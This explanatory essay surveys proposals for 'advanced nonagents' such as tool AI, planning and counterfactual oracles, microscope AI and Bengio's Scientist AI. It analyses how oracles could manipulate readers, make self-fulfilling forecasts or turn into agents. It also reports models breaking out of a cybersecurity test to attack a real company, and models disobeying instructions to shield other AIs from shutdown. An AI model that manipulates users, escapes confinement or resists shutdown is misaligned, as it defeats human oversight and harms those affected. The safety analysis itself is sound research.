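# Advanced nonagents: can powerful AI avoid being an agent, and would that be safe?

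## The steps of an agent, and whether capable thinking needs them all

An advanced nonagent is a computer program with powerful cognitive abilities that leaves out at least one of the steps an agent takes to turn knowledge into chosen actions. It might forecast events or draw up plans without acting on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed the term in 2016. Many of the dangers that researchers expect from very capable AI come from systems that choose actions to achieve results, because almost any result is easier to achieve with more resources, without human interference and without being switched off. A program that could do useful thinking without choosing actions in this way might avoid those dangers and still be useful.

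Yudkowsky, in *Advanced nonagent* (2016), a short entry on the explanatory website Arbital, divided the work of a standard agent into five steps:

1. It observes reality.
2. It builds a model of reality from its observations.
3. It uses the model to forecast the effects of possible actions or policies.
4. It chooses among the policies by applying its utility function to their consequences.
5. It carries out the chosen policy.

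The agent then observes what its action did, and the loop starts again. A policy here is a rule for what to do in each situation. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the agent can rank outcomes and average their numbers, weighted by probability. *Standard agent properties* (Yudkowsky, 2015) explains why the preferences have to be numerical. A ranking of three outcomes does not determine whether getting the middle one for certain is better than a coin flip between the best and the worst, and an agent in an uncertain world constantly faces such choices. Real agents lack the computing power to examine every action, so they only approximate the ideal.

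An advanced nonagent, or "advanced pseudoagent", is a cognitively powerful program that carries out some of these activities but not all. MIRI classifies the concept under Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, which lists abilities that would make an AI powerful enough to raise serious safety problems. These include general intelligence and "big-picture strategic awareness", meaning that the AI's model of the world includes facts such as that it runs on hardware and that people can switch the hardware off. They also include consequentialism, which means choosing actions by their expected consequences. To resist being switched off, an AI would need both awareness of the switch and consequentialism that reaches across many domains. A chess engine has neither, because although it chooses moves by their expected results, it forecasts only positions on a board.

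Yudkowsky distinguished agency in this sense from the idea of an autonomous AI that acts in the world on its own drives. A program that sits idle until somebody types a request can still be fully an agent if it then selects its output for the effects that output will have.

### A planner that ignores persuasion, and an imitator

Yudkowsky's main example is a planning oracle. An oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to questions, and this one answers with a plan, π₀, intended to do as much good as possible. An ordinary agent in its place would choose the plan with the highest value of

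E[U | do(π₀)],

which is the expected utility (E[U]) of the world that results from putting out the plan. The oracle instead maximises

E[U | do(π₀), humans obey the plan].

It takes for granted that the operators follow the plan, and works out how good the results would be in that case.

Suppose plan A is worth 100 if the operators follow it, but it is strange and demanding, so there is only a 30% chance that they will. Plan B is worth 60 if they follow it, and there is a 90% chance that they will. A plan that nobody follows is worth 0. The agent multiplies each plan's value by the chance that it will be followed, gets 30 for plan A and 54 for plan B, and outputs plan B. The oracle compares 100 with 60 and outputs plan A.

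The difference matters more when the program can also choose how to word its plans. If the agent finds a way of presenting plan A that raises the chance that the operators follow it from 30% to 60%, whether by explaining it honestly or by frightening them, its score for plan A rises to 60 and overtakes its score for plan B. The agent therefore has a reason to look for such a presentation, while the oracle has none because it scores plan A at 100 however it is worded. Changing the formula removes the incentive to manipulate, but it also means that the program will produce some plans that nobody will use.

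The oracle still searches for plans by their consequences, so an error in its utility function produces a flawed plan, which obedient operators will carry out. If the program treats obedience as evidence about the state of the world, it may also favour plans that people would follow only when things were already going well. For example, a plan to declare a public holiday might score highly even if holidays do little good, because people would obey it only when there was no crisis.

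Yudkowsky said the oracle could also be described as an agent that leaves the last step, acting, to people, but he considered this description loose. If the program still chose by the ordinary formula, its plans would simply be its actions, and getting people to carry them out would be one more problem for it to solve. On his account, the design's safety comes from how the program chooses, and leaving the acting to people adds little.

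The other example changes both the forecasting and the choosing. An imitation-based system tries to produce an action indistinguishable from that of the person it imitates. It does not forecast the action's consequences, except when it must do so to predict what the person would do. This exception is large, because people plan, and predicting a planner's action well may require working through the plan.

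### Four ways to fail, and what success would take

Designers usually propose nonagents to remove some danger of agency while keeping the useful powers. Yudkowsky saw two general ways this could fail. The parts of agency may be impossible to separate in practice, or removing enough of them may leave a program that is safe but useless. He gave four hypothetical cases.

- A designer gives an AI only a text channel and treats its output as advice, but the program still puts out whatever text it expects to have the best effects, so that the text is its action and the readers are part of the environment it works on.
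- An AI that only computes probabilities, a type to which Yoshua Bengio's more recent "Scientist AI" proposal is related, loses out to rival designs because it cannot choose its next thought by what the thought would achieve.
- An imitator turns out to need consequentialist reasoning in order to imitate people who reason that way, and the dangers of such reasoning come with it.
- A system that learned its policy purely through reward ends up planning inside that policy, out of sight of the designers, because the policies that planned earned the most.

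Yudkowsky offered these as possibilities. The probability estimator is the case most open to doubt. When it chooses which calculation to run next, it chooses by results, but those results are things like a more accurate estimate in less time. In principle, it could search over its own calculations as narrowly as a chess engine searches over moves. Arbital's catalogue points out that selection by results can occur in many of an AI's internal processes, not only in its main loop, and ties the danger to how wide a range of options the selection covers. So the dispute is over whether an estimator good enough to matter could keep that range narrow, and the 2016 entry does not settle it.

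Yudkowsky thought that to make a sensible proposal, designers would have to understand how agency divides along natural lines, which properties of an advanced agent lead to which safety problems, and which cognitive functions a particular "pivotal" task requires. They might then find a property that causes the danger and that the task doesn't need. He thought most actual suggestions fell well short of this. When people proposed simply building an AI that answers questions, he asked how its internal operations are organised, and what it would do to avert the consequences of somebody else building a more agent-like AI.

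The word "pivotal" sets a very high standard. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an act that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use the term for an event that secures a win or makes one much more likely. One candidate is a limited AI that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. Curing cancer does not count, and neither does proving the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof does not resolve the problem of making advanced AI safe. The entry describes both Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as safe AIs with no pivotal use.

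A more serious example is a heavily confined oracle that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A computer checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable, and the oracle has very little room to influence anyone. The oracle might well advance mathematics, and mathematics might help with AI safety, but Arbital rejects that defence because the oracle would be only one of a large number of contributions. The definition is deliberately narrow, to stop people from stretching it to cover whatever they already wanted to work on.

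Much of the pessimism about nonagents rests on this standard. Yudkowsky used it because a harmless program does nothing to stop the next group from building a harmful one. But a program that is no help with a pivotal act can still be very useful to a hospital or a laboratory, and someone who expects safety to come from many modest contributions will not accept that it is as useless as the painted rock.

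### Does capability force agency?

Yudkowsky wrote that researchers talk about agents because the concept "seems to carve a lot of important concepts at their joints", while the alternatives tend to look unnatural. A stronger view is that any sufficiently capable mind must, as a matter of logic, be an agent. Its supporters usually cite results and arguments about coherence, meaning consistency among preferences and beliefs.

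They start from the money pump. Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one dollar for each move to something he prefers. He starts with A and pays a dollar to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back. Each trade looked like an improvement, but he now has what he started with and three dollars less. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses the example of a job candidate who cycles through three contracts, bribing the dean for each switch. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy because another strategy, here refusing to trade, does strictly better.

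Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) extends the reasoning from rankings to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing. She gave four apples for each orange but got back only two for one and three for the other, so no single exchange rate fits all her trades. Someone who never wastes fruit in this way must behave as if each kind had a consistent relative value, and those values function as utilities.

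When outcomes are uncertain, probabilities matter too. Suppose someone values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A fair coin flip that yields one orange on heads and three plums on tails is then worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, so they should trade an apple for the flip. Further arguments of the same type aim to show that anyone who avoids dominated strategies must act as if they were multiplying utilities by probabilities. Yudkowsky conceded that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He added that if a machine far more intelligent than people did slip, people would probably not be able to see it, so it would still look coherent to them.

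If this is right, advanced nonagents seem unlikely. A very capable program would waste nothing, a program that wastes nothing maximises expected utility, and a program that maximises expected utility sounds very much like an agent.

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) disputes the last step, from maximising expected utility to having goals. For any policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a), where h is the history so far and a is an action, that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it maximises utility. This construction works even for a robot that only twitches, or a program that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both are expected-utility maximisers and nobody can exploit either of them, but neither has a goal in any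 ordinary sense.

The trick depends on letting utility attach to whole histories. A trader with circular preferences who pays three dollars to go round in circles is irrational if judged by what he holds at the end, but perfectly rational under a utility function that scores that history highest. The theorems constrain behavior more if utility attaches only to states of the world at a given time, but Shah argued that they don't require an AI to have preferences over states. He also saw no contradiction in a system that knows how the world would develop under each possible intervention and never uses that knowledge to choose its actions. He fully agreed that nobody would build such a system, but said that this is a fact about what people choose to build and doesn't follow from a theorem about intelligence.

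In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) challenged an earlier step in the argument. The best-known theorem in the area, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, holds that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. The theorem does not show that an agent which violates an axiom will waste resources. That claim depends on money-pump arguments, and Thornley objected that these are not theorems because they rely on substantive assumptions that may be false.

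His chief target was completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an AI has no preference between saving a library and saving a wetland, and adding a small sum for the library's roof does not change that. Any bonus would break an exact tie, so the AI's preferences must have a gap. A trader could exploit the gap with a money pump, first giving the AI the wetland in exchange for the library with the bonus, then giving it the library without the bonus in exchange for the wetland. The AI has no objection to either trade, but together they leave it worse off. It can avoid this trap by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Its preferences then remain incomplete, and no single utility function describes them. Thornley judged that the money pump argument for completeness depends on an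 assumption that is probably false.

Defenders have mostly accepted Shah's logic but disputed its importance. A 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Yudkowsky had already said in his essay that logic alone cannot determine what anyone should want. The essay's conclusions apply to someone who is already trying to get something, such as apples or lives saved, so they do not apply to the twitching robot, which is not trying to get anything.

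Katja Grace gave the most developed answer in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She used "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. On her view, coherence concerns a system's internal preferences as well as the behaviour an observer can fit a function to. A system whose internal preferences conflict is under pressure to change. It may notice that it is defeating its own purposes and reform itself, or the people and processes that produce such systems may keep the ones that succeed and drop the ones that make no progress. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concluded that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour but that some pressure towards it is likely.

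The argument seems to support a claim about selection, which is far weaker than a proof that capable minds must be agents. Where training scores a system by the outcomes it brings about, a policy that wastes its resources will score badly, even if its behavior maximizes some exotic utility function over histories. Where companies compete on finished tasks, the systems that finish them will spread. How strong these pressures are, and how far their effects reach beyond the training tasks, are empirical questions. Some incidents look like effects of this kind. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked a real company. The claim matters to anyone designing a nonagent because it gives a reason to expect agency from training that rewards results in the world, and much less reason to expect it from training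 in which those results don't affect the score.

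## Removing the action: tools, oracles and models that are only studied

The most direct way to turn an agent into a nonagent is to remove its ability to act and leave the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in May 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Since the software does not try to maximise anything by getting drivers to obey, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick them.

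On Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation, which finds the action that would maximise some parameter given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can have the software display the action rather than execute it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this separation, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to handle most intellectual tasks, probably would too.

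He had sketched the program a year earlier in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which the two men published with the notes of a call as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In words, the pseudocode runs as follows:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from the stored data.
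3. Score that outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. Report the winning action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He thought the resulting program could still be dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the program itself.

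Karnofsky's tool avoids the first failure in Arbital's entry on nonagents, in which giving advice becomes a way of acting, as long as a fixed routine produces its reports. The tool scores actions, much as Yudkowsky's planning oracle does, and no step compares possible wordings of the report.

### What the sketch takes for granted

Yudkowsky answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He objected that the sketch named four components without explaining how any of them worked: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a good plan and explaining it.

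The loop over every possible action cannot run as written, because an open-ended problem has an astronomical number of possible actions. Even Google Maps doesn't examine every route. A real planner searches selectively, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on the goal. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to illustrate how hard such a search can be. Anyone can work out exactly where a given series of moves leads, yet researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing new methods, and a tool that planned better than humanity would also have to carry out original research and write its own code. Karnofsky had imagined something much simpler, which was the human ability to predict, copied into faster hardware.

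A person also cannot check a plan that comes from a far stronger planner. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn must move, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user cannot see that the protein will fold as intended. The protein example is weaker now, because other software can predict the folded shapes of many proteins and a laboratory can make the molecule and test it. But such testing requires trying the plan on a small scale first, which is not possible with a plan to reorganise an economy.

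Suppose the designers therefore require that the user understand the plan. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how this could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, the patient believes it and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Because the forecast came true, scoring the program on the accuracy of its statements does not rule this answer out. Scoring it on the final outcome allows useful falsehoods, and scoring it on the user's happiness rewards talking people into taking drugs. Yudkowsky concluded that an instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody writes the mathematics.

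He did not claim that any particular failure was certain. He conceded that a planning oracle might turn out to be the right design, and that an oracle that never modified itself would spare its builders one part of the work. He admitted that he had made little progress in saying exactly what people gain by having to approve an AI's suggestions. He maintained most firmly that building a safe oracle would take nearly the same specialists as building a safe agent.

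As the argument continued in the comments, Karnofsky proposed a program that would print its plan and answer questions about the plan's effects, using fixed routines and no utility function. Yudkowsky replied with the example of two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program without the information that she values music may not list the loss as an effect, and one that listed every effect would never finish. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't work the way he thinks either, yet he can understand and correct its route by looking at the map. Yudkowsky thought the comparison worthless for a system as complex as a brain. He cited the winning entry in Netflix's film-recommendation contest, a blend of 107 algorithms whose individual suggestions were already hard to explain.

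Karnofsky's design is weakest at the reporting step. A large plan has too many consequences to display, so the program needs a rule for selecting which ones to show. A fixed rule will miss whatever its programmers failed to think of, while a rule that selects what the user would care about requires a model of the user. If the program also chooses its explanation by predicting what the user will believe afterwards, it is choosing text for its effect on a person, and Arbital's failure case applies after all. Designers can avoid this only by accepting cruder explanations.

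### When the best plan is to build an agent

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a program told to prevent human suffering. It might come up with two plans: kill everybody or cure all diseases. If the program is a tool, a person reads the plans and rejects the first.

His later post *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes a plan that would be harder to reject. Someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources at hand, including the tool itself, which may be the most capable planner available. For almost any goal, then, a very good plan is to run the tool as an agent with that goal, and this plan improves as the tool becomes more capable. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or could lead people to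 consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

Despite the title, the argument is about what a search through plans is likely to find, and it does not require the tool to want anything. A commenter on the post objected that a tool told to do a job and stop would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that stopping after the plan appears does not limit what the plan contains. Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than a similar one he had made before, and it has gaps. A plan to create an agent scores well only if that agent would reliably pursue the user's goal, and a careful user can turn down an open proposal to hand over control. Disguised proposals are more worrying, because a user who cannot follow a plan in detail cannot see what it would lead to.

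People may also take this step without the tool's advice. In their emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action and carries it out. Karnofsky agreed that adding one would probably be easy, but doubted that anyone sensible would want to.

### Bostrom's four types

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes tools as one of four types of AI. *Superintelligence 15*, part of Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool is a system not designed to behave in a goal-directed way. The types overlap, since an oracle can be either a tool or a full agent whose only permitted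 action is to answer.

Bostrom doubted that the list clearly ranks the types by danger, with the sovereign at the top, because each type could do more or less what the others do. An oracle can supply the blueprint for a sovereign, so calling a system an oracle does not limit what it can bring about. An oracle that works perfectly also gives its power to whoever asks the questions. A genie that describes what it is about to do and waits for approval is close to an oracle.

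Bostrom's doubts about tools came from treating a powerful tool as a search process. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, quotes his remark that "creative" plans, which satisfy the formal request in ways nobody intended, "come into view" once the software is capable enough. The search might also have to plan how to proceed, and it might find that more computing power would help. Bostrom therefore suggested that deliberately building an agent with carefully designed goals could be better than letting agent-like behaviour emerge by accident from a very strong search.

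In *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, Grace questioned the premise. A program could take in a person's plan and describe its main consequences without choosing its output for any effect on the world, and perhaps without searching through alternatives at all. She also distinguished two similar-sounding programs that do search. One looks for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if somebody carried it out, and the other looks for the message to its user that would produce the most paperclips. The first, like Yudkowsky's planning oracle, gives a plan the same score whether or not the user accepts it, while the second scores a message by the results of sending it, and so favors persuasive messages. This comparison is more useful than the four names because it shows that designers must control what the program searches through and how it scores each option.

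### Answers that change what they predict

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed several ways to control an oracle. Broadly, designers can limit what the machine is able to do, for example by isolating it physically, or they can shape its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers, however well it is isolated.

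An oracle's answers can influence what people do even when it aims only to be accurate. Suppose a government asks for the probability that a certain bank will fail this month, and publishes the answer. If the answer is 10%, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance of failure is in fact 10%. If it is 90%, they rush to withdraw, and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so a reward for accuracy does not determine which one the oracle should give, even though the second will probably ruin the bank.

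The usual ways of scoring forecasts can make this worse. Let F be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, let o be the forecast, and let the penalty be (F − o)². The expected penalty is then

Var(F) + (E[F] − o)².

If the forecast has no influence on events, the variance Var(F) is fixed, and the oracle minimises its expected penalty by announcing the true expectation. If the forecast does influence events, the oracle can also lower its penalty by making the outcome more predictable. Self-fulfilling forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a forecast of 99% would cause a panic that made failure 99% likely, its expected penalty would be only about 0.01, so an oracle that minimised its penalty would choose the forecast that starts the panic. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists a general form of this problem among Bostrom's worries, that an oracle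 may make a question easier to answer by simplifying or controlling its subject.

Navigation apps already create a milder form of this feedback. They direct so many drivers that they change the traffic they are meant to predict, and Branwen's essay mentions complaints about this in Los Angeles. One response to the problem is Bengio's Scientist AI, which trains a predictor so that the effects of its forecasts never influence which predictor training selects.

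### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An earlier response keeps the reward but changes when the oracle can earn it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made the pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and could send at least one message that would get it released. They called their main design the counterfactual oracle. On most occasions, the oracle gives its answer and shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which they called an erasure. An automatic process then waits until the true outcome is known and sets the reward by comparing the hidden answer with it.

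If I equals 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is the scoring rule, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

The oracle can receive a reward only during an erasure, so its best answer is E[F | erasure], the value it expects if nobody reads the forecast. An unread forecast cannot affect F, so the oracle again cannot influence the variance. If the bank has a 20% chance of failing without any forecast, the best answer is 20%, and the oracle no longer has an incentive to give either of the two self-fulfilling forecasts. It also has no incentive to manipulate readers, because its reward is already zero whenever someone reads the message.

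Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i. When investors saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. A company that would have earned 6, and for which the network predicted 6, therefore earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For the same company, a published forecast of 10.5 would have fulfilled itself, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle trained on published results would have been rewarded for predicting 10.5, which would have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle avoids this, but it predicts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, so its forecasts can be wrong once people read them.

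The design has other drawbacks. It can answer only questions whose outcomes an automatic system can check. It can usefully predict whether a treatment works only if somebody actually tests the treatment after an erasure. The operators must do without the answer after each erasure. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then take the second one's published answer into account. Learning is also slow. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, collecting 1,000 scored examples takes about 100,000 questions.

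The counterfactual oracle avoids the failure Arbital describes, and it is unusual in doing so while remaining an agent. It still chooses its text for the reward it expects, but its designers have arranged for it to earn no reward from influencing readers. This protection disappears if the oracle can tamper with the scoring process, or if training has produced a system that pursues something other than this reward.

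Their alternative, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every scored answer but confines the oracle to a short list of answers believed to be safe, such as yes and no. The text is still an action, and the designers rely on the list being too short for it to do much harm. An answer can still be self-fulfilling, since naming one share as next week's winner may push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warned against splitting a long answer between several oracles, because two five-bit messages might each be safe even if the combined ten bits were not.

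### Learning from a model without deploying it

A more radical proposal, which became known as microscope AI, is to study a model without ever using it as an adviser or an agent. Researchers train a model on some domain, examine its internal workings to learn what it has discovered, and use that knowledge themselves. Chris Olah, a founder of the field that studies what neural networks compute internally, suggested the idea, and Evan Hubinger set it out in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019).

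Microscope AI leaves less room than the other designs for the failure Arbital described. The model sends no message to a reader, and nobody has trained its internal workings to persuade the people who inspect them. People could still misuse the knowledge they extract, and a model that had learned to plan during training would still contain that planning. The main difficulty is that people may not be able to extract enough knowledge. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody can read a strong planner's reasoning is especially serious here, because the method depends entirely on reading it.

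*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), by Lisa Schut and colleagues, reports the clearest test so far. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers looked for directions in its internal activity that corresponded to strategic ideas, and kept only ideas that were missing from human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating the ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions of the same kind. All four improved. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice, but the result suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas that go beyond human theory. The grandmasters received no verbal explanation of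 the ideas. They learned from moves AlphaZero had selected to win, so the study relied on an agent's output as well as its internal activity, although AlphaZero was an agent only within chess.

In natural science, one of the strongest cases comes from a medical model. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported on its work with Prima Mente, which had built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers examined the model and found that much of its predictive information came from the lengths of the fragments, a marker that earlier work on the disease had not used. They could then build a simpler test based on fragment length alone, which doctors can evaluate without trusting the original model. Fragment length remains a candidate marker until studies of larger groups of patients confirm it. It is also a single measurable pattern,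 which is much easier to extract from a network than a plan with thousands of dependent steps.

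## Removing the choice: language models and Bengio's Scientist AI

A confined oracle may still choose its answers for their effects. Another kind of nonagent, the predictor, gives answers without making that choice. It is trained to give accurate probabilities or continuations and is not rewarded for what its outputs cause. The most familiar example is a large language model in the first stage of its training.

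### Is a text predictor an agent?

In that stage, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the token that actually followed more probable. It never scores a continuation by what readers do after reading it. To write text, ordinary software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Of Yudkowsky's five steps, the model learns about the world and makes forecasts, but it hasn't been trained to make choices based on their consequences.

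In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared such a model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a scene unfolds, and the scene can include people with plans, but the laws themselves don't have those plans. Similarly, a model given the start of a story about a swindler will continue with the swindler's schemes, and given the detective's side it will continue with plans to catch him. janus called the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. A character can behave like an agent without the model having that character's goals.

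Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, take much the same view. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues wrote that a model fitted to human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that further training or added software can easily make it goal-directed. Even if the predictor has no goals, a swindler it simulates can defraud real people if software connects the text to an email account.

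Because people plan, a good enough predictor of their text will almost certainly contain some planning, as in Arbital's imitator example. That planning is dangerous if it starts to serve a goal other than prediction, or if the person being imitated is dangerous. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argued in *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* (2025) that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, because an accurate imitator does roughly what a person would do in its place, and hardly anyone would try to wipe out humanity. They also rebutted six counterarguments, most of which describe a subroutine inside the imitator that takes control of the imitator's behaviour to pursue a goal of its own.

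This argument is persuasive for an accurate imitation of one ordinary person. But thousands of copies working together at high speed could do things that no individual can, and a prompt can make a model imitate a dangerous character as easily as a harmless one. A model may also encounter situations unlike anything in its training text, and nobody knows how closely it will imitate anyone in them.

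There is some evidence that models pick up unwanted behaviour from text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text which mentions undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way. If so, the character a model produces by default depends partly on what people have written about such behaviour. Bengio gave another example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Some models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He thought imitation of human loyalty explained this better than reward did, since it is unclear how protecting another AI would help the model. This evidence is weaker because companies usually train models with rewards as well as on text, so the behaviour could come from either.

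### From "X" to "somebody said X"

Bengio wants a predictor that does not imitate people. He and his colleagues proposed one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the mathematics of Scientist AI and argues for its safety.

The design starts by changing the training data. Most text records what somebody chose to say, which may be false or self-serving. Software would therefore rewrite the text so that every record is true. For example, "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a particular website published that claim on a particular date. A separate format would mark the few things the designers treat as facts, such as measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers could choose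 the format for a whole database at a time, so nobody would have to check statements one by one.

The predictor then has to infer whether X is true. Whenever it explains why somebody said X, the training procedure makes it assign a probability to X being true, as well as to other possible explanations, such as the speaker's motives.

Bayes' rule determines what those probabilities should be. It starts with a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and gives a posterior, the probability after it. Suppose a new drug has a 30% chance of working. There is a 90% chance that its manufacturer would claim it works if it does, and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so the claim raises the probability only to 33%. An independent trial has an 80% chance of succeeding if the drug works and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so a successful trial then raises the probability to 79%. A thousand websites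 repeating the manufacturer's claim would add almost nothing if they copied it from the same press release.

Scientist AI would apply this rule to any statement expressible in ordinary language, using a prior that favours theories with short descriptions. The full calculation is infeasible, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. A second component, the Explainer, proposes a few intermediate statements that bear on the question, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the network assigns a probability to each. Users can ask whether X is true, whereas an ordinary language model has learned to predict what a person would say about X. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest because it is designed only to approximate the posterior, whatever effect its answer will have. An answer that is honest in this sense can still be wrong if there is too little data or computing power.

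### Training that ignores consequences

The training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that the effects of releasing a prediction never influence the training score or which saved version of the network the developers keep. The training data are fixed in advance. If an answer changes the world, that change can enter a later training run only as ordinary data. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, which is still rewarded for accuracy when nobody reads its answer, Scientist AI receives no reward after training.

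The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating the release of an answer as an outside intervention and estimating what would follow. This addresses an objection to the 2025 proposal, that a predictor ignoring its own influence would be wrong about any world in which people read its forecasts. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the surrounding software chooses between them using a written rule, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm.

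Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement mathematically, using symmetry. In a simplified version of their example, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn, and published forecasts can influence its moves. Left and right are mirror images, so if an invariant predictor pulls the marker towards +5 when it is on one side of 0, it must pull equally towards −5 when it is on the other. This means it cannot steer the marker to +5 from every position, but it could hold the marker near 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on what symmetries are available, and many outcomes that people care about, such as whether a government survives, have no obvious mirror image. How this definition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences is still open.

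The last component is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the software uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds the figure. People decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. The rule treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, but in an emergency ward it often would not be.

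### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no goals of its own, but real training never gets that far. Bengio and colleagues therefore asked how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They defined this as one that, even behind the guardrail, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Their bound is

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

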